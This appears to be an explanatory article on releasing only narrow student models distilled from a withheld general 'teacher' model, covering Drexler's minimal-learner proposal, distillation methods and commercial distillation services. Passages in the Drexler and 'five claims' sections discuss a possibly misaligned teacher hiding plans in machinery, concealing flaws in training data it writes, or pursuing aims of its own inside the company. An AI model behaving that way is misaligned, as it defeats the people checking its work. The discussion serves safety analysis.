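# Keeping a general AI model in-house and releasing only narrow models trained from it

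## The proposal and its origins

A company that has built a very capable general AI model, one that can attempt almost any task in language, code or images, could keep it in-house, use it to build small models that each do one job, and sell only the small ones. The main reason to do this is safety. People can use a general model for harm as well as good, but someone who buys a model that does one dull job presumably cannot do much harm with it. Companies already use large models to help build small ones, but withholding the large model is unusual.

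For example, a hospital group might order a model that assigns billing codes to discharge letters. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a letter describing the diagnosis and treatment, and a clerk turns it into a list of standard codes that an insurer uses to work out what to pay. The hospital group would write a specification describing what the letters look like, which set of codes applies, how many errors it will tolerate, and what computers the model has to run on. It would also supply some letters that its own clerks have already coded, with the names removed.

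The general model then produces the training examples. It may write thousands of made-up discharge letters with the right codes attached, or it may read real letters and label them. (Examples that a model writes, rather than ones people collect from the world, are called *synthetic data*.) Engineers train a small model on these examples until it gives much the same codes as the general model would. They test it on letters they kept out of the training, and they check for abilities that the hospital group didn't order. If they are satisfied, the company sends the small model to the hospital group and keeps the general model in-house.

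In this story the general model is the *teacher* and the small model is the *student*. *Distillation* trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, or the probabilities the teacher gives to possible outputs. The hospital group receives the student's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without anyone's permission and retrain it for another purpose, so it matters whose weights leave the company. Using the teacher to write discharge letters is *internal deployment*, which means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. Delivering the student is *external deployment*, which covers both downloadable weights and access through an online service. The proposal is to allow external deployment only for students and keep the teacher for internal use.

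The hospital group could instead get its codes by sending its letters over the internet to the general model, with the company limiting what the model does for it. Shevlane (2022) describes arrangements of this type as structured access, in which the developer permits "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system instead of distributing it. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thinks this works best when the system runs in the developer's cloud, and less well when it runs on the user's own hardware. By that reasoning, sending a set of weights to a hospital looks like a step backwards. A defender of the proposal could reply that the safeguard is now the student's own limits rather than an interface to a powerful model, so that if the student really can do nothing except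 assign codes, the company has little left to restrict.

### Drexler's minimal learner

The idea of getting safe specialists out of a dangerous generalist is older than today's language models. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, worked out a version of it for systems far more capable than people. He wrote it as a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in the wake of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had suggested that good solutions to the problem of controlling superintelligent agents might be a long time coming, and Drexler wanted to know what could be done in the meantime. He assumes a deliberately awkward situation:

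1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement. AI systems can build systems more intelligent than themselves, and those systems can do the same.
2. The content and workings of these systems are effectively opaque.
3. The pressure to apply AI is strong enough that people will exploit superintelligence widely.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems that superintelligent agents pose.

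An interim method is necessary because there is pressure to apply the technology before the control problem is fully solved. Drexler thinks it unwise to count on people waiting, since the applications could be extraordinarily profitable and could also add to science, wealth and health. He therefore looks for low-risk applications, which he hopes would allow more time to solve the problem and perhaps provide capable help in solving it.

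Drexler makes one more important assumption, outside the numbered list. The capacity for recursive improvement must arrive before the system becomes a dangerous agent in its own right, or researchers must be able to return to an early saved copy (a *checkpoint*), from before any trouble, and develop the capacity again along a different, controlled path. This assumption lets him apply his methods in what he calls "a non-adversarial context", where the system may be opaque but is not yet trying to defeat the people using it.

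Given all this, Drexler treats AI improvement as an operation with three inputs: the system that does the rewriting, the system that it rewrites, and a standard of success. If the standard is "smarter", the operation yields a smarter AI. Drexler changes the standard:

> Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The "MDL" in the report's title stands for *minimum description length*, the length of the shortest description from which one could rebuild a thing, which measures how much information the thing contains. The powerful system tries to write the most compact version of itself that still passes a set of tasks. Drexler chooses those tasks to test learning, so the compact version has to do well on a broad range of things *after* someone has taught it from a suitable curriculum. If this works, the result is a system that knows very little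 at the start but can learn nearly anything. Drexler admits that the measure needs more work. He rules out a description in terms of Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) as impractical, and suggests one in a high-level programming language, perhaps with a library of ready-made algorithms.

Drexler argues that a superintelligent system would make a small model because compactness is an engineering target like any other. In his view, a system that can build a compact chess-learner can build a compact general learner in the same way, and self-modification poses no special difficulty because the task is to produce another system. This is reasonable, but it depends on the non-adversarial assumption. If someone suspects strategic behaviour, Drexler again suggests restarting from an unproblematic checkpoint and adding distillation steps along the way.

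The compression is meant to discard knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is language. Infants can learn any vocabulary without already having one, so a general learner does not need one either. Word lists take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so a system compressed to be small would drop them. The learner could not then reconstruct them unaided, because a Chinese or Klingon dictionary cannot be derived from first principles. The same is true of most of history and biology, and of the parts of chemistry that depend on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. But Drexler expects the distilled learner to keep some of the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic, at least implicitly, since learning seems to require them.

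Drexler applies the argument to plans as well. A specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain a lot of information about that world, and none of it helps with learning in general, so compression would tend to remove it. A hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery that the task needs. Drexler replies that a capable distillation process would presumably replace tangled machinery with new, compact machinery that does the same thing, and that nobody has to understand the needless complexity to discard it. But the process that does the replacing is the same opaque system whose plans are in question, so there would be little reason to trust it without the non-adversarial assumption.

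Once the learner has little knowledge left, people can control what it is taught, which Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. Trainers teach copies of the learner general learning skills, then teach each copy one specialty and record everything they show it. The resulting specialists can be narrow and extremely able. His examples include theorem provers, computer architects, and a system that needs no knowledge of politics to solve the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft together. A second round of distillation can then reduce a specialist to what its task requires, even to the point where it no longer learns. Restarting it from the same checkpoint for every job stops it from accumulating information from those jobs, and fixed interfaces can limit its inputs and outputs to, say, mathematical expressions.

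Drexler concedes that metering has a limit, because a system may infer things that nobody taught it. The bounds on inference are sometimes clear, but he says they "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system learns from samples of informal knowledge about the world. Discharge letters are such samples, since they mention drugs, families, jobs and injuries, and a capable enough system could learn a good deal from them besides billing.

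Narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so Drexler proposes to combine them. His appendix sketches an engineering system in which one specialist talks with the user in words and sketches, and another turns the conversation into a physical specification. Others generate designs and evaluate them using simulations, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue, which gives the system a kind of memory confined to engineering. The safety argument is weakest here, as Drexler points out, because people could assemble safe components into a system with "emergent and effectively unconstrained" capabilities. He therefore says that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. He adds that planning a circuit and planning a strategy lie on one continuum. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, a much later forum post, raises the same concern. It favours a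 market in specialised models on safety grounds but allows that someone might chain them into something general. Drexler claims only that his techniques could enlarge the range of uses that people can recognise as safe. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report, it described the extent of that range as an open question.

### What present-day distillation does differently

Drexler's distillation is nearly the opposite of the kind in the billing-code order, though they share a name. Drexler's method first empties the system, then teaches it from material that people have selected. In present-day distillation, the student learns from the teacher's own knowledge. If the company followed Drexler, it would train a blank learner on the code book and a stack of audited letters, and could list everything the learner had ever seen. In the arrangement described above, the student learns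 which code fits which letter from thousands of the teacher's judgements, and nobody can list what went into them.

Drexler's 2015 argument is less reassuring when applied to present-day distillation. His method deals with an opaque system by discarding its contents, whereas present-day distillation uses the opaque system as the source of the student's training text. The company can still read the synthetic letters and check the codes, which is a form of metering, but the opaque system wrote that text. Drexler's reasons for expecting a specialist to lack all knowledge outside its field therefore do not apply to a student trained this way. Evidence that the student lacks such knowledge would have to come from testing.

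In 2015 Drexler could say that his separation matched research practice, because a deep learning system had a short abstract specification and acquired its bulky content only in training. That is less helpful when the system people want to use is a trained language model, which acquired its ability to learn from a prompt together with its knowledge of the world. Drexler foresaw such entanglement and proposed distillation as the way to undo it. But his method requires an AI that can rewrite AI systems into minimal learners on request. The billing-code order has the great practical advantage of not needing one.

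### The TinyStories comment

The proposal first appeared in its present form in a one-paragraph comment under a forum post about children's stories. *TinyStories* (2023) studies how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. Models with around 125 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after long training. This could be because English is hard, or because the training text is too varied, so that a small model trained on an encyclopedia, for example, uses its capacity on facts. Ronen Eldan, a researcher who described the work in Quanta Magazine, hoped that small models would find short stories with a limited vocabulary more manageable.

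Writing enough stories by hand was impractical, so two large models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote them, using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, well under a tenth of the size of the models that had failed, were trained on this collection and produced consistent stories several paragraphs long in almost perfect grammar. GPT-4 also scored their stories separately on qualities such as grammar and creativity. Writing stories for toddlers is easier to get right than writing a discharge letter, however, because a story can go in many directions and still be fine, whereas the letter has a correct list of codes.

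Ulisse Mini introduced the *TinyStories* paper to LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI risk, in a post of the same name on 28 May 2023 (Mini, 2023). Mini highlighted a finding relevant to safety checks, that the small models seemed much easier to interpret than large ones and had individual neurons that responded to recognisable kinds of word. A commenter on the post saw both commercial and safety implications in the work. In the commenter's proposal, a user would submit a design specification for a task. The company with the strong AI would have it create a custom dataset, and would then train a "smaller simpler narrower model" on that dataset. After some safety verification of both the dataset and the small model, the user would get full access to the small model's code and weights.

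The commenter offered the proposal as another way for outsiders to benefit from a strong AI without its developer releasing it. The commenter thought it could be safer than letting customers query the strong model directly, at least if that model is "quite strong and not well aligned", meaning that its aims may differ from its developers', because producing a dataset and a small model is a relatively bounded task that people can supervise. To fill an order, the company asks the strong model for one dataset, which doesn't change while people inspect it, whereas a customer with direct access can ask the model for anything at any time.

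The commenter also noted that large technology companies were already doing something similar because a product that has not launched has no user data to train on. A company can use a large model to generate plausible user input, train a small model on it, and retrain the small model on real input after a beta test. This shows that training small models from a large one is workable, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a company doing this to make up for missing data has no particular reason to care whether its small model is also good at other things.

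The comment goes further than Drexler's report in one respect. Drexler assumes that the original system is not yet adversarial, whereas the commenter recommends the arrangement specifically for a strong model that may be badly aligned, and has that model write the training data. The proposal relies on safety verification to address this added risk, but the comment does not specify what the verification would consist of. Clerks might read a sample of the synthetic letters and find nothing wrong with the codes. It is less clear whether they would catch a flaw that the teacher model had some reason to conceal, or one that no reader would recognise as a flaw.

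### Five claims

The case for keeping a general model in-house and releasing only narrow models trained from it depends on five claims. Someone could accept several of them and still reject the proposal.

1. **Students are good enough.** The hospital group will compare the student with its own clerks, and with any general model that a competitor is willing to sell. If the student misses the rare and expensive codes, the customer will go elsewhere, and the general capability that the company withheld will reach it from another supplier.

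2. **Students stay narrow.** A *narrow model* does its assigned task well and little else. A student that reads discharge letters needs some medicine and a fair amount of English, and may pick up more of both than billing requires. Whatever it can do beyond the order is its *off-task capability*. Since the hospital group holds the weights, the claim has to survive retraining by the customer, or by whoever steals the files.

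3. **Outsiders cannot rebuild the teacher.** Each student carries some of the teacher's knowledge out of the company. One billing-code model gives away very little. A company that fills ten thousand different orders gives away more, and a rival might collect the students, or their answers, and train a general model on them. Locking up the teacher's weights would then have protected less than it seemed to.

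4. **The teacher is safe inside.** Withholding a model from customers does not switch it off. The teacher still reads specifications, writes data and perhaps runs the training, close to the company's own code and to the weights of every model it sells. If the teacher has aims of its own, or if an employee misuses it, the fact that no outsider could log in will be of limited help.

5. **The company can afford to withhold it.** The general model is likely to be the most expensive thing the company has made and the thing that customers would pay most to use. Selling students one order at a time has to bring in enough to pay for the teacher and its successors, in a market where competitors may sell their general models directly.

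## How a teacher model trains a student

Engineers can train a student on the teacher's probabilities over possible answers, text the teacher has written, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or its scores for the student's own attempts. Each carries different information, so the choice affects how much the student learns from the teacher. That in turn affects whether students are good enough, whether they stay narrow, and whether anyone can rebuild the teacher from them. An outsider who can only send questions to the teacher cannot make full use of all four.

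### Soft labels

Suppose a discharge letter describes a man who arrived with fever and breathlessness, and three codes are plausible for his main diagnosis: bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and heart failure. The teacher reads the letter and gives each code a raw score, called a *logit*. Say the logits are 5, 3 and 1. A function called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

> p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

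Here z_i is the logit for code i, and T is the *temperature*, a number that the engineers choose. The usual setting is T = 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly (the first row adds up to slightly more than one because of rounding):

| Temperature | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

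A *hard label* would contain only the answer, "bacterial pneumonia". The full row of probabilities is a set of *soft labels*. From the second row, a student can also learn that viral pneumonia is a serious alternative for a letter like this one, and that heart failure is a much weaker one. Over many letters, it can learn which conditions have similar descriptions. The first row contains the same ranking, but the second row's higher temperature gives the unlikely codes enough weight to affect training.

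Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the temperature because probabilities very close to zero hardly influence the student, even when they carry useful information. For example, a good model might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give a differently shaped 2 the reverse, which is useful information about their shapes. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) similarly notes that if the teacher is too confident, its soft labels are close to hard ones and there is little point in using them.

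The student's training then minimises a loss with two parts:

> Loss = a · CE(y, p_S) + (1 − a) · T² · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The correct code is y, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. (The subscript T stands for "teacher", and the T in T² is the temperature.) CE is the *cross-entropy*, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct code, at temperature 1. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over all codes of p_T · log(p_T / p_S), with both models at temperature T. It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the soft ones. They wrote the second part as a cross-entropy too. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large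 Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the two versions train the student identically because they differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher, which stays fixed.

Raising the temperature weakens the soft labels' effect on the student by roughly a factor of T². Multiplying by T² offsets this, so engineers can try different temperatures without changing the value of a.

If a student starts by giving each code for the pneumonia letter a probability of one third, training on the hard label raises the logit for bacterial pneumonia and lowers the other two by equal amounts. Training on soft labels at T = 1 lowers the logit for heart failure about 1.5 times as much as the logit for viral pneumonia. At T = 2, the ratio is about 2.7.

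Hinton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

A language model produces its output in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so it has a row of probabilities like this for every position in the text. Each row covers the model's whole vocabulary, so the student's and teacher's rows can be compared directly only if both models use the same vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running the teacher over the training text once, recording the logits (or only the largest few, to save space), and then training many students from the recording, which would suit a company with many similar orders.

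### Teacher-written text

Engineers can also ignore the probabilities and train the student on what the teacher writes. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over complete sentences, but the number of possible sentences is far too large for anyone to add up the terms. So they replaced the whole distribution with a single sentence, the one the teacher considers most likely. Their recipe has three steps:

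1. Train the teacher.
2. Run it over the training inputs and save its best output for each. Kim and Rush found this output approximately with *beam search*, which keeps a handful of the most promising partial sentences at each step.
3. Train the student on the saved outputs as though people had written them.

If ŷ is the saved output for an input s, the loss is −log p_S(ŷ | s). This only crudely approximates training on the teacher's full distribution of outputs. In translation experiments, the teacher's top translation held on average only 1.3% of its probability for one language pair and 2.3% for another, so the training data left out most of what the teacher might have written. Even so, a small student trained this way came close to a much larger teacher.

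In the billing-code order, if the teacher only labels real letters, the student gets one list of codes from it for each letter. If the teacher also writes the letters, the student gets more, because the letters reflect what the teacher has learned about how doctors abbreviate, which drugs go with which illness and how long people stay in hospital. Some of this helps with billing, but some is medical knowledge that the student doesn't need for that task.

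A student can also learn the teacher's probabilities from text, if the teacher samples its answers instead of always giving the most likely one. If asked a thousand times for the pneumonia patient's main diagnosis at T = 1, the teacher will answer "bacterial pneumonia" about 867 times, "viral pneumonia" about 117 times and "heart failure" about 16 times. Kevin Lu and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab point out in an October 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*, that training on sampled text has, on average, the same objective as training on the full probabilities. But sampling takes more text. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once in a million samples, whereas the logits show its probability immediately.

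### Reasoning steps

Many current models write out their working before they answer, and engineers can train a student on both the working and the answer. The loss is the same as for any other teacher-written text. Suppose the letter also mentions heart failure, and the teacher writes that this is an old problem, that the doctors treated the man with antibiotics, and that the laboratory grew bacteria from his sputum. This working gives the student the reasons for the code. If the student trained only on codes, it would need many examples to learn that an old illness in the notes is usually not the reason for the stay.

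Training a student can take a large amount of text. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger reasoning model's worked answers to 400,000 problems, and the smaller model reached 60% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The early gains took relatively few problems, but the team estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million. They also cite evidence that a student can copy a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. A billing model with that fault would write persuasive reasons for the wrong code, which might be worse than giving none.

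Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, isolated the contribution of the reasoning by leaving the student's weights unchanged. They had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write short notes on its methods, each with a line about when to use it. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then looked up notes while it worked. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 on spatial puzzles and from 0.50 to 0.68 on matching the columns of two tables, but did not improve on word puzzles or competition mathematics. After examining the notes it used, the researchers concluded that a note helps when it applies to many problems and supplies a step that the student would otherwise skip. Notes should therefore suit much of billing, where the same rules apply to many letters. A rule for a rare operation is more like the mathematics notes, which contained new techniques that few test problems needed.

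### Scoring the student's attempts

So far the student has learned from text it did not write. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Suppose it starts a long list of codes with heart failure when the man has pneumonia. The teacher rarely makes that mistake, so the training text has few examples of what should come next, and the student may add more codes that fit heart failure. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how early errors can cascade in this way.

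In the worst case described by Song and Zheng, a student makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's text, and one error can spoil everything after it. The total error over n tokens can then grow in proportion to εn², so an output ten times as long could have a hundred times the total error. Errors have little room to build up in a short list of codes, but they have much more if the student writes out its reasoning first.

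In *on-policy distillation* the student therefore practises on its own output. Thinking Machines Lab's version goes as follows:

1. The student reads a letter and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and, for each token, returns the logarithm of the probability that it would have given to that token at that point.
3. The engineers subtract this number from the student's own log-probability for the same token.
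4. Training makes tokens less likely where the difference is positive, because the student favoured them more than the teacher did, and more likely where it is negative.

Averaged over what the student writes, the difference is the *reverse KL*:

> KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = E[ log p_S(x_t | x_<t) − log p_T(x_t | x_<t) ], where the student writes x

Here x_<t stands for the letter and everything the student has written before token t. If the student writes "heart failure" with a probability of 0.5 where the teacher would give it 0.016, the penalty is log(0.5 / 0.016), or about 3.4. If it writes "bacterial pneumonia" with a probability of 0.3 where the teacher would give it 0.87, it gets a reward of about 1.1. Because the teacher scores every later token with the student's mistakes left in the text, the student can learn what to do after making them.

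Thinking Machines Lab compares this method to having a chess coach who grades each of your moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, is like playing without a coach, and training on teacher-written text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions you would never reach. In one example from the post, a small model answers a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin a wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

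Reverse KL also differs from the KL in the soft-label loss, which researchers call *forward KL*. Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, so a small student may spread its probability over more possibilities than it can handle. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not, so the student may settle on one good answer and drop the others. Agarwal and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a separate choice from who writes the text, and found that the best direction depends on the task. Losing the alternatives would probably not matter to a hospital that wants one code per letter, but it might matter to one that wants doubtful cases flagged for a clerk.

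On-policy distillation works poorly for outputs the student never produces. If the student never tries the code for a rare and expensive operation, the teacher has no attempt to score. Penalising the wrong code does not help much. As Song and Zheng explain, a penalty on one token raises the logits of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a code with a probability near zero gets almost no increase. Engineers therefore usually train the student on written examples first, then on its own attempts.

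The student also has to be good enough for the teacher's scores to be useful. Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAD* that the teacher's corrections are mostly noise when the student's attempt makes no sense. Their method starts with easy problems and skips the roughly half of tokens on which both models are already confident. It moves gradually from forward to reverse KL where the teacher is unsure. Their student averaged 58.2% on six mathematics tests before training, 59.2% after plain on-policy distillation and 64.0% after the new method, while the teacher averaged 75.4%. Adding the easy-to-hard ordering to the other two changes raised the student's average by only 0.3 points, although they describe it as the foundation of the method.

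A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only when the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers something the student has not already seen in training.

### Who can use each channel

Researchers call a method *white-box* if it uses the teacher's internals, such as its logits, and *black-box* if it needs only the teacher's text. Training on full soft labels is white-box. So is token-by-token scoring, because it requires running the teacher over the student's text and reading off the probabilities. The developer of a closed model can use both of these methods. It can also train the student to imitate the activity in the teacher's inner layers, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) lists as another white-box method. Training on teacher-written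 text or reasoning steps is black-box, so anyone who can obtain the text can do it.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because companies decide how much of a model's output to show. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, describes a setting that returned the probability of each token in an answer, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives. Outsiders can use these as partial soft labels, but not for on-policy distillation, because that needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and the setting covers only text the teacher wrote. Companies can also withhold text, such as a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the unedited reasoning of a model whose weights the company has released, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer the same feature "for the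 time being".

Outsiders can now do a version of on-policy distillation. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the teacher's probabilities with a marking scheme. For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student makes eight attempts. The teacher compares them and writes four to twelve weighted pass-or-fail criteria. It then marks each attempt without being told which model wrote it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt passes.

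With the same teacher, student and problems, the student averaged 45.9% on four mathematics tests when its answers were scored with the marking scheme, against 32.8% when they were scored with logits. Hong and colleagues also measured how well each signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The marking scheme scored 0.90 and the teacher's probabilities only 0.35, perhaps because the teacher gives fluent mistakes a higher probability than correct answers in an unfamiliar style. This is strong evidence against the idea that hiding a model's logits protects it from on-policy distillation, although the direct comparison covers one pair of models and one subject.

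### What the billing-code order exposes

Suppose the list of codes for one letter takes 20 tokens, and both models have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The channels then expose very different amounts of the teacher:

| Channel | What the teacher supplies for one letter | What an outsider could get |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 2 million probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary at each of 20 positions | At most a few of the largest |
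| Teacher-written text | 20 tokens, plus the letter if the teacher wrote it | All of it |
| Reasoning steps | Perhaps several hundred tokens of working | Only what the company displays |
| Scoring attempts | One number for each token the student wrote, about 20 per attempt | Marks and criteria in text, if the teacher will write them |

In the proposed arrangement, the hospital group receives only the student, and none of this training material. The table is therefore a rough guide to what could end up in the student, and to what a rival could collect if the company ever sold access to the teacher. It is rough because most of the 2 million probabilities are close to zero, and because the numbers from scoring accumulate as the student makes more attempts.

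Soft labels for a narrow task can carry knowledge beyond that task, as Hinton and colleagues found with their digits. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its bias against answering "3". When they trained it on just 7s and 8s, it got only 13.2% of all the test digits wrong after a similar correction, although it had never seen the other eight digits. It had learned what they look like from the small probabilities the teacher gave them. A billing model trained on soft labels from heart and lung patients might likewise learn something about kidney codes.

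Training on a teacher's on-policy scores can also give the student habits that nobody intended. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a student that picked up its teacher's shorter style of reasoning when trained on the teacher's guidance alone, with no reward for the task. Students can also pick up traits that are much less visible.

Some channels are also easier for people to inspect than others. The dataset check that the LessWrong commenter proposed works for teacher-written letters, codes and reasoning, which a clerk can read, but hardly works for millions of probabilities. With on-policy distillation there is no finished dataset to check, because the student writes the text during training and the teacher adds only numbers. The company could save everything and look at it afterwards, or use written marking criteria, which a clerk could at least read. To approve all the material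 before training starts, it has to rely on the teacher's text and reasoning, and it probably needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

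## Distillation services and what the customer receives

Several companies already let customers train a small "student" model from a large "teacher" model. The customer chooses both models from a list, supplies examples of the task, and pays to train and run the student. A hospital group could order a billing-code model this way. But the providers built these services to make AI cheaper and faster to run, and they generally sell access to the teacher too.

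### Which services still run

OpenAI launched its service on 1 October 2024 with three tools, described in *Model Distillation in the API* (2024). Stored Completions saved a customer's requests together with the teacher's answers. Evals scored a model on the customer's own tests. The third tool was for *fine-tuning*, or further training of an already trained model, in this case on the saved answers. OpenAI's example used GPT-4o as the teacher and GPT-4o mini as the student, though customers could distil any of its models. Developers had previously done this by hand with separate tools. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the launch a usability improvement and a "minor rebranding" of OpenAI's existing fine-tuning features. Microsoft offered Stored Completions too, and *Code First Distillation with Stored Completions in Azure OpenAI Service* (Rouzbahman, 2025) announced a public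 preview of a version that customers could control from their own code.

OpenAI is now closing most of its service. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start from 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI scheduled Evals to shut down on 30 November 2026. Finished student models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for students based on GPT-4.1 nano meant 23 October 2026. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asks whether the money spent on them will have been wasted.

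Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers distillation through Bedrock, where customers can rent models from many developers. It opened a preview in December 2024 and a general release in May 2025. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* still listed five teachers in September 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that most of the combinations no longer work for a new customer:

| Teacher | Students | Position in November 2026 |
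|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Nova Pro, Lite and Micro | AWS had set the teacher's retirement for 14 September |
| Nova Pro | Nova Lite and Micro | On neither of AWS's retirement lists |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, 3.2 1B, 3.3 70B | Teacher retired on 7 July |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 1B and 3B | The 3.2 students retired on 7 July; the 8B student closed to new fine-tuning on 30 September |

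AWS's *Nova Premier* gives the date for Nova Premier and describes the model as suited to distillation, among other uses. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* relays a report that Amazon is moving resources from several Nova models to a new frontier model. That appears to leave Nova Pro as the only working teacher. AWS also says distillation is unavailable for Anthropic's models, with no confirmed return date.

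As of mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* listed one teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. Customers had to request access, which Google granted for an initial 30 days. Google also has a separate service for open models, which Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* illustrates with Llama 3.1.

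Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, has a newer service that can train a student from one company on the outputs of a teacher from another. In Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the teacher comes from Moonshot AI and the student from Alibaba.

### A billing-code order on Bedrock

Suppose the hospital group chooses Nova Pro as the teacher and Nova Micro as the student. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes what happens next.

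The hospital group writes a file of prompts, each containing an instruction and a discharge letter, and gives Bedrock permission to read it. It can add a few letters that its clerks have already coded, which Bedrock may use as examples of good answers. Google's service takes only prompts, and Google recommends at least 1,000. Using prompts alone suits customers who have plenty of letters but no clerks free to label them.

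Bedrock then runs the teacher on the prompts. It may also generate similar prompts and have the teacher answer those, up to a total of 15,000 prompt-and-answer pairs. AWS charges the customer for the extra calls at the teacher's usual rate. AWS says the answers go straight into the student's training, but this does little to hide them from the hospital group, which can send any of its letters to Nova Pro and read the reply. If the group already uses Nova Pro for billing, it may have months of replies in its logs, and Bedrock can train the student on those instead.

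Google's teacher produces its reasoning as well as its answers, and the student trains on both. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer fully disclose their models' reasoning to users. A Gemini student can therefore learn from reasoning that a customer could not collect by paying for the teacher's answers. Google's diagram of the process also includes the word "distributions", which could mean soft labels, but the accompanying text doesn't explain it.

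Google samples the teacher's answers and trains the student on them in one operation. The customer gets the finished student and ten intermediate versions of it. Google does not list the teacher's answers among the results or specify whether the customer can read them. If the customer reuses the same prompts later, the teacher has to answer them all again, which suggests that the customer has no saved copy of the answers.

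Bedrock sets aside some of the pairs for validation and trains the student on the rest. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now available in preview* (2024) listed evaluation among the steps Bedrock automates. Google leaves more of the evaluation to the customer. It recommends testing the student on prompts that were not in the training file and comparing its answers with those of the original Gemini 2.5 Flash and the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers can make the comparison with the teacher only because Google also lets them use it.

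The student stays on the provider's servers. AWS promises that "only you can access the final distilled model", which means exclusive use through Bedrock, and the workflow has no step for downloading the weights. During the preview, AWS required customers to reserve computing capacity before they could use a student; its guide now also covers payment by use. Google puts the student in its own registry and gives the customer an address to send requests to. Customers of these services therefore rent a student that only the provider can copy, unlike the hospital group in the billing-code example, which receives a file it can run on its own computers.

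Customers can hold the weights of a tuned model if they start from an open one. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that Amazon's new open-weight coding model, Ergo, can be tuned on AWS and used on customers' own servers. However, Amazon has published the weights of this starting model, so it is not a teacher kept in-house.

### Claims about accuracy, speed and price

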